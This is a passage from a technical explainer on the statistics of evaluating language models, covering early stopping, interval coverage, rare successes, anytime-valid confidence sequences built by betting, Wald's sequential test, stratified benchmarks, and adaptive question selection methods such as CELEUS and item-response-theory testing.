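Pilditch also simulated the group model on 20, 50 or 100 questions with ten trials each, without early stopping. When the true average was between 10% and 90%, the 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and variation between questions, and concludes that optstop guarantees the width of an interval but not its coverage. A narrow interval means that the posterior is concentrated, but the true value may still lie outside it.

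The difference between the two targets explains almost the whole shortfall. The simulation checked whether each interval contained the population mean, but the intervals were for the average over the questions in the run. With the simulation's settings, the choice of questions and the trial error each contribute half of the variance in the estimate of the population mean. An interval that allows only for trial error is therefore too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Its limits lie 1.88/1.41 = 1.33 true standard errors from the centre instead of 1.88, which gives 82% coverage. The same reasoning predicts an average width of 7.1 points, and Pilditch reports 7.0.

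More trials per question would make this worse, because they narrow the interval without reducing the error from the choice of questions. An evaluator who needs coverage of the population mean has to compute an interval that includes the variation between questions, and stop when that interval is narrow enough.

When the true success rate was exactly 0% or 100%, none of the intervals contained it. This is partly because optstop keeps every question's success rate between 0.25% and 99.75% as a numerical safeguard, so the intervals can't contain a rate outside that range. That is a serious limitation for measuring dangerous abilities that a model shows once in a thousand attempts.

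### Rare successes

Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost always fails. A loop with a 5-point target and a uniform prior stops after 71 straight failures, as it does after 71 straight successes. An error of a point or two is harmless when a model is answering school mathematics problems, but the main purpose of testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may be to distinguish one that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

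After $n$ independent trials without a success, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. This limit is lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit in the section on single scores, which has 0.025 instead of 0.05.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 71 | 4.1% | 49% |
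| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

A model with a 1% success rate would have about an even chance of producing no successes by trial 71, when the loop would stop. At that rate, an attacker who could try 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated trials on the same questions each count as a full observation only when estimating the fixed-benchmark mean. If a model fails all ten trials on each of 30 questions, the upper limit on its average for those 30 questions is 1.0%. The upper limit for the population mean is 9.5%, because the population may include other questions that the model always solves, and only 30 questions have been sampled to estimate how common those are.

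optstop is more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target, and it makes the fallback five times as strict. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the factor of five, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 available trials, with little further gain.

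That test applied the caution to every estimate below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. The unprotected run stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. If optstop compares that estimate with the threshold, the default setting would not have activated the caution, and the run would still have ended at 120 trials. Evaluators looking for rare abilities should raise the threshold to several percent.

A better solution is to set the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion, as McGrath and Burke (2024) argue in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*. A margin of 2.5 points is reasonable for a success rate of 50% but useless for one of 1%. To measure a rate of 1% to within half its value (±0.5 points), the normal formula requires about 1,520 trials, of which about 15 would be successes. For a rate of 10%, the same relative precision requires about 140 trials and 14 successes.

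Since the number of successes needed hardly changes, an evaluator can continue until the model has succeeded a set number of times, such as 15. The number of trials is then random and tends to be larger when successes are rarer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) gives versions of the normal, Wilson and exact intervals for this stopping rule. If the model never succeeds, the evaluation never stops, so the evaluator also needs to set a maximum number of trials. An evaluator who reaches that maximum without seeing a success can report the upper confidence limit on the success rate, which is 0.1% after 3,000 independent trials.

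## Which intervals remain valid whenever the evaluation stops?

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each result, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. An ordinary 95% interval $C_t$ for a true value $\mu$ makes a separate promise at each sample size $t$, while a confidence sequence makes one promise for all of them:

$$\text{ordinary: } P(\mu\in C_t)\ge 0.95 \text{ for each } t, \qquad \text{sequence: } P(\mu\in C_t \text{ for every } t)\ge 0.95 .$$

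With a 95% confidence sequence, at most 5 in 100 evaluations ever produce an interval that misses the true value, no matter how many times the evaluator looks at the results. That share keeps growing with the number of looks if the evaluator uses ordinary intervals, as the section on repeated looks explained. The confidence sequence's guarantee, which statisticians call *anytime-valid*, lets the evaluator stop for any reason, report the current interval and resume later if more funding becomes available.

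In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated a comparison with no true difference, stopping as soon as the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval rose above zero. This produced a false winner in 16.4% of 10,000 runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look. A confidence sequence checked over the same period produced no false winners.

### Betting against a score

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences for any score between 0 and 1. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value $m$ for the true score. Each result $x$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by

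$$1+\lambda(x-m).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size and direction of the bet, and the gambler must choose it before seeing $x$. Keeping $\lambda$ between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ ensures the wealth never becomes negative.

If $m$ is the true score, $x-m$ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet, and no strategy can make money on average. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. The average final wealth is still at most 1. If a share $q$ of all games reaches the threshold, those games alone contribute at least $q/\alpha$ to the average, so $q$ can't exceed $\alpha$. Savage's limit on how often a false hypothesis gains tenfold odds follows from the same argument.

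For a 5% error rate the threshold is 20. Take $m=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, so that a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. After 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, the wealth is $1.5^9\times0.5=19.2$. One more right answer raises it to 28.8, and the analyst rejects a true score of 50%. (This assumes that the wrong answer came among the first eight. Eight straight right answers would already have brought the wealth to 25.6, and a value once rejected stays rejected.)

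To get an interval, the analyst plays a separate game against every candidate score $m$ and keeps those against which the wealth has not reached 20. The wealth against the true score reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so the analyst discards the true score at most that often. After the 10 right answers and 1 wrong one, the wealth against $m$ is $(2-m)^{10}(1-m)$, which is at least 20 for every $m$ up to 54.1%. This is the lower limit of the confidence sequence. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a single planned look would be higher, at 63.6%.

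The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever the evaluation stops. The average of several e-processes for the same hypothesis is also an e-process. One divided by an e-process works as a p-value that the analyst may check after every result.

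The argument requires the expected value of each result, given all earlier results, to equal the true score. Questions that share a passage break this condition, since three right answers in a row on one passage make a fourth more likely. If the passages are drawn independently and each has the same number of questions, the analyst can treat the average score on each passage as a single result.

### How large should the bets be?

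The guarantee holds for any bets placed in advance, but bad bets make the interval wide. Suppose the true success rate is 60% and the gambler keeps betting against 50% with $\lambda=1$. The average change in the logarithm of the wealth is $0.6\ln1.5+0.4\ln0.5=-0.03$ per trial, so the gambler will probably go broke despite betting in the right direction. With $\lambda=0.4$, the average change is $+0.02$, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 trials.

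For right-or-wrong answers with a true success rate $p$, the bet that makes the wealth grow fastest is

$$\lambda=\frac{p-m}{m(1-m)} .$$

The analyst doesn't know $p$, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a bet based on the results so far:

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\,t\ln(t+1)}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is an estimate of the variance from earlier results. They cap the bet at half or three quarters of its permitted maximum. For a score near 50%, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.25 at the 100th result and 0.07 at the 1,000th. Smaller bets suit the later stages, when the remaining candidates are all close to the observed score. The estimated variance also lets the gambler bet more when results vary little, which makes the intervals much narrower than those of methods that assume the worst-case variance.

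Another solution, which the statistician Herbert Robbins developed, is to divide the starting money among many gamblers with different bets and add up their wealth. If they cover all values of $p$ uniformly, then after $S$ right answers in $n$ trials their total wealth is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nS m^S(1-m)^{n-S}} .$$

Against $m=0.5$, this is the Bayesian calculation from the section on repeated looks, in which it took eight straight wins to pass 20.

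A gambler who bets only that the true score is above $m$ produces only a lower limit. To get an interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the money between a gambler who bets that the score is above $m$ and one who bets that it is below. With an even split, the 28.8 in the earlier example contributes only 14.4, and rejecting 50% takes one more right answer.

### Drawing questions from a fixed benchmark

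The order in which the evaluator draws questions determines which score the sequence estimates. To estimate the fixed-benchmark mean, the evaluator can pick a question at random each time, allowing repeats, and run a new trial. The expected value of every result is then the fixed-benchmark mean. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build confidence sequences for this mean in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Some versions draw certain questions with a higher probability than others, and the next section discusses these.

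If each question gets one trial, the evaluator can instead shuffle the benchmark and go through it without repeats. The sequence then estimates the score of one complete run. This narrows the intervals because the results so far limit what the remaining ones can be. On a benchmark of $N$ questions, if the final score will be $m$, the remaining questions must average

$$m_t=\frac{Nm-(\text{right answers so far})}{N-(\text{questions so far})},$$

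and the gambler bets against $m_t$ instead of $m$. Suppose a model has answered 60 of 100 questions and got 36 right. A final score of 50% would require it to get only 14 of the last 40 right, or 35%. With $\lambda=1$, a right answer now multiplies the wealth by 1.65 instead of 1.5, and a wrong one by 0.65 instead of 0.5. Scores below 36% or above 76% are already impossible, and after the last question only the exact score remains.

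That exact score still has trial error as an estimate of the fixed-benchmark mean, and both errors as an estimate of the population mean. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models on a fixed pool of questions, deals with the population mean by splitting the 5% error rate between the confidence sequence and a margin that depends only on the pool size $N$. The margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha_2)/(2N)}$, where $\alpha_2$ is the margin's share of the error rate. With an even split, it is 4.7 points on each side for a pool of 1,000 questions and 1.2 points for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The evaluator can therefore run out of questions before reaching the precision target.

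### Comparing two models after every question

To compare models A and B, the gambler bets on the paired difference $z$, which is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise. The gambler backs A by multiplying the wealth by $1+\lambda z$ after each question, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If A is no better than B, $z$ averages zero or less, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Questions with $z=0$ leave the wealth unchanged, much as they don't count in McNemar's test.

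Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers, with $\lambda$ set to 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. In the earlier example with 200 questions, A won 30 disagreements and B won 14. The five gamblers end with 1.6, 2.4, 5.0, 14.4 and 11.7 units. Their average of 7.0 is below the threshold of 20, so A's lead is not established. A single planned McNemar test of whether A is better would give a p-value of about 1%. Even a gambler who knew the best fixed bet, 16/44, in advance would have only 19.6 units. If the models kept winning at the same rates, the average would reach 20 after about 290 questions in total. To detect a lead by either model, an evaluator runs a second game for B and raises both thresholds to 40.

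Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared anytime-valid testing with a planned test on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten, four were too small for a planned test on that many questions to detect with 80% power. Anytime-valid testing roughly doubled the threshold for declaring a difference, but only one more gap fell short, because the other eight were either large enough to pass both thresholds or too small to pass either.

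### Wald's test

The oldest method of this kind is Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, which decides between two hypotheses stated in advance. After each result, the analyst multiplies a running ratio by the probability of that result under the second hypothesis and divides it by the probability under the first. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted rate of wrongly choosing the second hypothesis, and $\beta$ the permitted rate of wrongly choosing the first. Sampling stops when the ratio rises to about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ or falls to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

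If the first hypothesis is that A wins 50% of its disagreements with B and the second is that A wins 60%, each win for A multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=20\%$, the test stops in favour of 60% when the ratio rises to 16 or in favour of 50% when it falls to 0.21. By Wald's approximations, the test needs an average of about 95 disagreements if the true rate is 60% and 66 if it is 50%. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 153.

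A gambler who bets against 50% with $\lambda=0.4$, the best bet when the true rate is 60%, gets the same multipliers. Likewise, the bet of $\lambda=1$ in the first example amounts to testing 50% against 75%. Wald's test is efficient because the analyst names the alternative in advance and allows the test to end in favour of the first hypothesis.

The test's weakness is that both hypotheses may be wrong. If A really wins 55% of disagreements, the test still stops after about 106 disagreements on average and chooses 60% in roughly a third of cases. It also produces no interval, whereas a confidence sequence would show that 55% was still possible.

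Wald's test suits questions with only two possible answers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses it to calculate how much text an observer needs to tell which of two models predicts language better. With each token (a word or part of one), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows on average by the difference between the models' log losses per token. If that difference is 0.01, the ratio reaches 20 after about 300 tokens. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, although real text can depend on words far back.

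### How much wider are the intervals?

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the 5% error rate of an ordinary interval applies at a single sample size, while a confidence sequence must keep the total error rate across all sample sizes to 5%. The next table compares the normal interval with the confidence sequence based on uniformly spread gamblers, for a model that answers half the questions correctly.

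| Questions so far | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±15.5 points | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.9 points | 2.0 |

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a similar figure. One of its sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grew by a factor of 100,000. The ratio can be larger when a model rarely fails or rarely succeeds. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, the 95% upper limit on one measured rate rose from 6.6% with a fixed-size method to 19.2% with an anytime-valid one. At least some of this increase is necessary. The anytime-valid intervals contained the true value at every look in all of the paper's simulations, but in only about 26% of them when the intervals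 were shrunk to 60% of their width.

A method whose intervals are twice as wide needs about four times as much data to reach the same precision. For a score near 50%, reaching ±2.5 points takes about 5,700 questions with the sequence in the table and 1,537 with an ordinary interval. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* reports simulations in which anytime-valid intervals needed two to seven times as much data to reach a given width as a slightly cautious version of the ordinary interval. That version also kept its coverage. An evaluator who stops only when the interval is narrow enough should therefore use a method designed for that, such as Frey's rule from the previous section.

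Confidence sequences are worth their extra width when the decision to stop depends on which model is ahead, or when the final amount of data is unknown. In these cases they can save data, because a large difference shows up early. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) simulated experiments planned for 190 periods. At the end, the confidence sequence was about twice as wide as the ordinary interval (11.56 against 5.61), and it detected the effect less often (79% of the time against 90%). But it allowed the experiment to stop after 70 periods on average.

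### Benchmarks with several subtasks

Many benchmarks compute the overall score as a weighted average of subtask scores. An evaluator who only wants to know which model has the higher overall score can use a *pooled* design. For each comparison, the evaluator randomly picks a subtask, with probability equal to its weight, and then a question from it, and runs both models. The expected value of the paired difference is then the gap between the models' overall scores, so a single confidence sequence is enough.

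A *stratified* design keeps a separate confidence sequence for each of $J$ subtasks. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) studies a case that calls for this design, testing whether a larger model beats a smaller one in each of ten parts of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. With 161 questions per part, the larger model led by an average of 22.8 points in one pair of models and 9.0 in another. A confidence sequence for the pooled average would never show whether the larger model was no better in one of the parts.

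Adding up the separate sequences to get the overall gap gives a wider interval. Each sequence must use an error rate of $\alpha/J$ so that all of them hold simultaneously. Adding the weighted widths also allows for every subtask being wrong in the same direction, although independent errors mostly cancel. For $J$ equal subtasks, Hait shows that this makes the overall interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide, so the evaluation needs at least about $J$ times as much data.

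Hait measured how many more comparisons stratification requires by replaying recorded answers to MMLU's 57 subjects under 100 different prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct led Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct by 9.8 points when the subjects were weighted equally. The pooled design established the lead after a median of 305 paired comparisons, and the best stratified design after 30,385. In a simulation with four subtasks, the medians were 965 and 4,520. Together, the stricter error rate and the added widths should produce roughly a 120-fold difference for 57 subjects, which is close to the hundredfold difference in the replay.

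There are intermediate options. An evaluator may want the conclusion to hold under several weightings, such as equal subjects, equal questions and extra weight for science. Hait tested these three with one shared stream of questions:

| Claim about the two models | Median paired comparisons |
|---|---|
| One is better under equal subject weights | 205 |
| One is better under all three weightings | 285 |
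| An interval for the gap under each weighting | 445 |
| An interval for each of the 57 subjects | more than 23,000 |

The figure of 205 is lower than the earlier 305 because the evaluator tested in only one direction and checked after every 10 comparisons instead of every 100. The designs for three weightings chose subjects in proportions calculated from the complete data, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, so 285 and 445 are somewhat optimistic.

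The hundredfold saving also depends on a weak baseline. Hait acknowledges that adding up 57 intervals is needlessly cautious for an overall gap, and that a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, which Hait did not test, combines the evidence from the subtasks more efficiently. The comparison is a good reason not to build an overall interval from many small ones, but it doesn't show that stratified sampling itself is inefficient.

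## Does choosing questions adaptively save trials?

A question adds little information if the evaluator can predict that the model will almost certainly solve it, so it is better to ask questions whose results are hard to predict. Predictions can come from earlier models' results on the same questions, a smaller model's answers, or the probabilities that the tested model assigns to its own answers. But questions picked this way no longer represent the benchmark, so a plain average of the results would be wrong. Some methods draw questions with known, unequal probabilities and weight the results to correct for the selection. Others fit a statistical model of how hard each question is and use it to estimate ability from the results.

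### Correcting for the choice

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions, and the evaluator predicts a result $\hat y_i$ between 0 and 1 for each. The true result is $y_i$. The evaluator draws one question, choosing question $i$ with probability $q_i$, and computes

$$\hat S=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j+\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{Nq_i}.$$

The first term is the score the model would get if every prediction were right. The second takes the prediction error on the question drawn and divides it by the probability of drawing that question, so errors on rarely drawn questions count for more. Statisticians call this an *inverse-probability-weighted* correction. Averaging over all the questions that might come up, $q_i$ cancels:

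$$E[\hat S]=\frac1N\sum_{j}\hat y_j+\sum_i q_i\,\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{Nq_i}=\frac1N\sum_i y_i .$$

The predictions cancel too, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad. The evaluator only has to fix the predictions and probabilities before seeing the result, and give every question some chance of being drawn. If the model's answers vary between trials, the estimate still averages to the fixed-benchmark mean.

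In the next example, a model solves three of four questions, so its score is 75%. The predictions average only 50%, and the prediction for question 2 is badly wrong. The evaluator mostly asks questions 3 and 4, whose results seem least certain.

| Question | Prediction | Result | Probability of drawing it | Estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 275% |
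| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 25% |

The four estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 75%. Without the correction, the average would be 60%. The impossible estimate of 275% arises because the evaluator rarely draws question 2, so keeping the estimates unbiased requires giving its error a large weight when it is drawn.

Such estimates make the method noisy. The variance of one draw is

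$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_i\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{q_i}-\Big(\frac1N\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)\Big)^2 ,$$

which is smallest when each $q_i$ is proportional to the size of the prediction error. In the example, the estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of 71 points. The ideal probabilities would reduce this to 37 points by drawing question 2 half the time, but the evaluator can't know which prediction is wrong. Drawing all four questions equally often gives 47 points with the predictions and 43 points without them, so here the clever choice is worse than no choice at all.

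### CELEUS

*CELEUS* combines this correction with the betting method from the previous section. The evaluator draws questions one at a time, without repeats, from a large pool. After each draw, the true result replaces the prediction for that question, and the corrected estimate becomes the next result the gambler bets on. The evaluator stops when the interval is 5 points wide.

The predictions, or *surrogate scores*, come from the tested model's own answer probabilities. For right-or-wrong grading, the surrogate score is the predicted chance of an error, calculated as the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities would differ. If the model gives one option 90% and another 10%, the surrogate score is $1-0.9^2-0.1^2$, or 18%.

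A smaller model, such as Llama-3-8B, then answers the same question. The method provisionally marks the tested model's answer as an error (1) if the two models disagree and as correct (0) if they agree. The question's weight is the difference between this number and the surrogate score, which in the example is 0.82 if the models disagree and 0.18 if they agree. To set the probability of drawing each remaining question, the evaluator spreads 40% equally over all of them and divides the other 60% according to their weights.

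The experiments used six pairs of models, each with a tested model and a smaller one, and ran each pair 50 times on each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG News contains news items to sort by topic. The table gives the median number of questions graded before a run stopped.

| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting, uniform draws | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
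| CELEUS without predictions, uniform draws | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| Saving of full CELEUS over standard betting | 54% | 60% | 62% |

Most of the saving comes from how the interval is built, not from how questions are chosen. The method in the second row draws questions uniformly and uses no predictions, yet it achieves 62% to 82% of the saving. Predictions and unequal probabilities together save a further 18% to 37%.

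The baseline also requires many questions. An ordinary interval of the same width needs at most 1,537 randomly sampled questions if the sample size is fixed in advance, which is fewer than the median for full CELEUS on any of the three datasets. The savings are therefore relevant to an evaluator who needs an interval that stays valid each time the results are checked.

CELEUS reduces the number of answers that need grading but not the number of trials, because the tested model has to answer every question in the pool before the evaluator can compute the surrogate scores. The method is worthwhile when grading needs a human expert or an expensive model, but pointless when the evaluator has an answer key and the main cost is running the model. Once the answers and scores exist, the extra computation is worthwhile if a grade costs more than about 1 to 3 milliseconds of computing time.

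A controlled experiment varied the quality of the predictions and the quality of the question choice separately. Good predictions had a squared error 80% lower than a baseline predictor's, and poor ones did no better than the baseline. The experimenters made the best choice of questions using the true prediction errors, which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

| Predictions | Choice of questions | SST-2, median graded | MMLU, median graded |
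|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Uniform | 16,854 | 7,348 |
| Poor | Using the true errors | 8,060 | 2,434 |
| Good | Uniform | 2,718 | 1,678 |
| Good | Using the true errors | 1,830 | 1,339 |

On both datasets, good predictions with questions drawn uniformly at random worked better than poor predictions with the best method of choosing questions. When effort is limited, evaluators should therefore improve their predictions before they improve how they choose questions.

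An interval for the population mean also includes the margin from the previous section. That margin depends only on the size of the pool, so grading more of the pool's questions can't reduce it. With a pool of 1,000 questions, the margin is 4.7 points on each side, so the interval is at least 9.4 points wide. A total width of 5 points requires a pool of more than 3,500 questions, even if the evaluator grades them all. The three pools in the experiments had 68,000 to 128,000 questions, so the margin added only about 1 point to the width. The margin assumes a randomly drawn pool, so for a hand-picked benchmark, only the interval for the pool itself has a guarantee.

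### Groups learned from the results

*CELEUS* criticizes an earlier method, Cer-Eval, that also draws questions from a pool until the interval is narrow enough. Cer-Eval divides the questions into groups and samples most from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. If results within each group are similar, a few questions from each are enough for a narrow interval.

The proof that Cer-Eval's intervals are valid assumes fixed groups of questions, but the practical algorithm keeps redrawing the groups using the results so far. It can put the questions the model got right in one group and those it got wrong in another. Each group then appears to have no variation, although results on the remaining questions may vary as much as before.

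To test this, the CELEUS researchers simulated questions with error rates from 10% to 90% and gave Cer-Eval only question descriptions unrelated to those rates. Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. Because the researchers designed the simulation to expose the flaw, it shows that Cer-Eval's coverage can fail, but not how often it fails on real benchmarks. On MMLU, CELEUS also needed 16% to 37% fewer grades than Cer-Eval for all six pairs.

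### Why uniform sampling is hard to beat

Hsu and Shekhar study a setting where choosing questions adaptively can save trials. They predict a new model's success on each question from earlier models' results on the same benchmark, so the new model only has to answer the questions drawn. They make these predictions with a statistical model developed by Wu, Nair and Candès and update them after every answer. They then compare two ways to build a confidence sequence.

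One is to bet on the corrected estimate $\hat S$, as CELEUS does. Very uneven sampling is a serious problem for this method. If the least likely question has probability $h$, one surprising result can move the estimate by as much as $1/(Nh)$, and the gambler must bet little enough to survive it. Against a candidate score $m$, the largest safe bet is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{m+1/(Nh)} .$$

With uniform sampling, $Nh$ is 1, so the limit for $m=0.5$ is 0.67. If the evaluator spreads only 5% of the probability uniformly, $Nh$ can fall to 0.05 and the limit to 0.049, about 14 times smaller. The gambler then has to bet cautiously on every question because a few are rarely sampled. CELEUS reduces this problem by spreading 40% of the probability uniformly. In tests of shares from 10% to 60%, the best values were mostly between 30% and 50%.

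The other construction uses *reverse information projection*. For each candidate score, the evaluator finds the set of success probabilities closest to the predictions among those that average to that score. After each result, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by the result's probability under the predictions, divided by its probability under that closest set. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid bet makes the wealth grow faster on average.

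Wrong predictions slow this method more than they slow betting. Suppose the predicted success rate is 95% on every question, and the candidate score is 90%. A right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true rate is 95%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.017 per question on average. If the true rate is 85%, it falls by 0.058 per question on average, so the evaluator gains no evidence against the candidate score even though it is wrong. The interval remains valid but stays wide until the predictions improve.

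Hsu and Shekhar tested both constructions on simulated models with 500 questions. Their adaptive rule chooses the sampling probabilities that should make the wealth grow fastest against whichever end of the current interval is harder to rule out. Even when they supplied the true success probabilities, betting needed far more questions with this rule than with uniform sampling.

Hsu and Shekhar then used predictions based on real models' results on MMLU-Pro and simulated five kinds of new model. Some resembled the earlier models, while others were much stronger or found different questions hard. They compared uniform sampling, the adaptive rule, and two mixtures of these that also included questions chosen to improve the predictions. No rule was best for every kind of model, and betting with uniform sampling was competitive for all five. With only 16 runs per kind of model, small differences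 between the rules are uncertain.

Choosing questions adaptively can save little even when the evaluator knows each question's success probability exactly. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With uniform draws, using them as predictions reduces the variance of each estimate from 1/4 to 1/6, a saving of one third. Switching to the best sampling probabilities, which follow the Neyman allocation from the section on planning, saves only another 7%. The switch saves more when most results are certain and the evaluator can tell which ones.

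### Adaptive tests of ability

School and university examiners have long used *computerized adaptive testing*, which gives harder questions to test-takers who do well and easier ones to those who do badly. The method relies on *item response theory*, a family of statistical models of ability and difficulty that includes the Rasch model from the section on repeated trials. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

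$$P_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}} .$$

Here $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the success rate rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

A question's *Fisher information*, $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$, measures how informative its answer is about the model's ability. The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, so 16 such questions give a standard error of 0.5. A question that the model solves 95% of the time provides only 0.0475 units, so the same standard error requires 85 such questions. An adaptive test therefore updates the ability estimate after each answer and asks the most informative question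 left.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 earlier models. They then tested successive versions of six other models saved during training. To check whether an estimate from one benchmark applied more broadly, they used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The table gives the average error in the predicted rank.

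| Questions asked | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring by ability, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. The choice of questions matters more for reducing noise between saved versions of a model. With 500 questions, a measure of this noise was 10.2 for plain accuracy, 10.9 for ability estimated from random questions and 4.9 for the adaptive test. The adaptive test also includes fewer mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. Sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions when chosen adaptively and 0.75 when chosen at random.

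An adaptive test can stop once the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 questions early in its training and over 80 midway through. This precision is enough to follow a model's progress but not to rank models of similar ability. If two models have standard errors equal to the gap between them, the z-score of the difference is only 0.7. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also stops at a chosen standard error, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. It picks each question at random from the five most informative.

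*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous scores, such as the similarity between a model's translation and a reference. The expected score $\mu$ follows the same curve, and the variance is $k\mu(1-\mu)$, where $k$ measures how noisy the scores are. To rank several models, testing continues until the estimated probability that each neighbouring pair is in the right order exceeds 97.5%, or the budget runs out. Clearly separated models get few questions. For a close pair, the method gives priority to testing the model that is cheaper to run.

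A test of adaptive ranking used five datasets and 21 models, repeatedly ranking four models with questions calibrated on the other 17. The adaptive ranking used 2% of the questions and had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random questions. About 88% of pairs were therefore in the right order with adaptive questions, and 81% with random ones. The adaptive method was right on 99% of the pairs it ordered with confidence, but it reported 51% of all pairs as ties, while the full data left only 26% undecided.

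### What the savings depend on

The 2% figure excludes the trials used for calibration. Each of the 17 calibration models answered every question at four temperatures, or 68 full evaluations in total. If each later test saves 98% of a full evaluation, the method saves trials overall only after about 70 tests, the figure that Balkır and colleagues report. A developer who tests every saved version of a model will soon reach that number, but someone who evaluates three models on a new benchmark won't. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on optstop, also points out that new benchmarks may have no calibrated questions, and that safety tests may need to cover every question anyway.

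Calibration goes out of date as well. If no earlier model solved a group of questions, they all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test will quickly give these questions to a stronger new model, but their difficulty ratings don't separate the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

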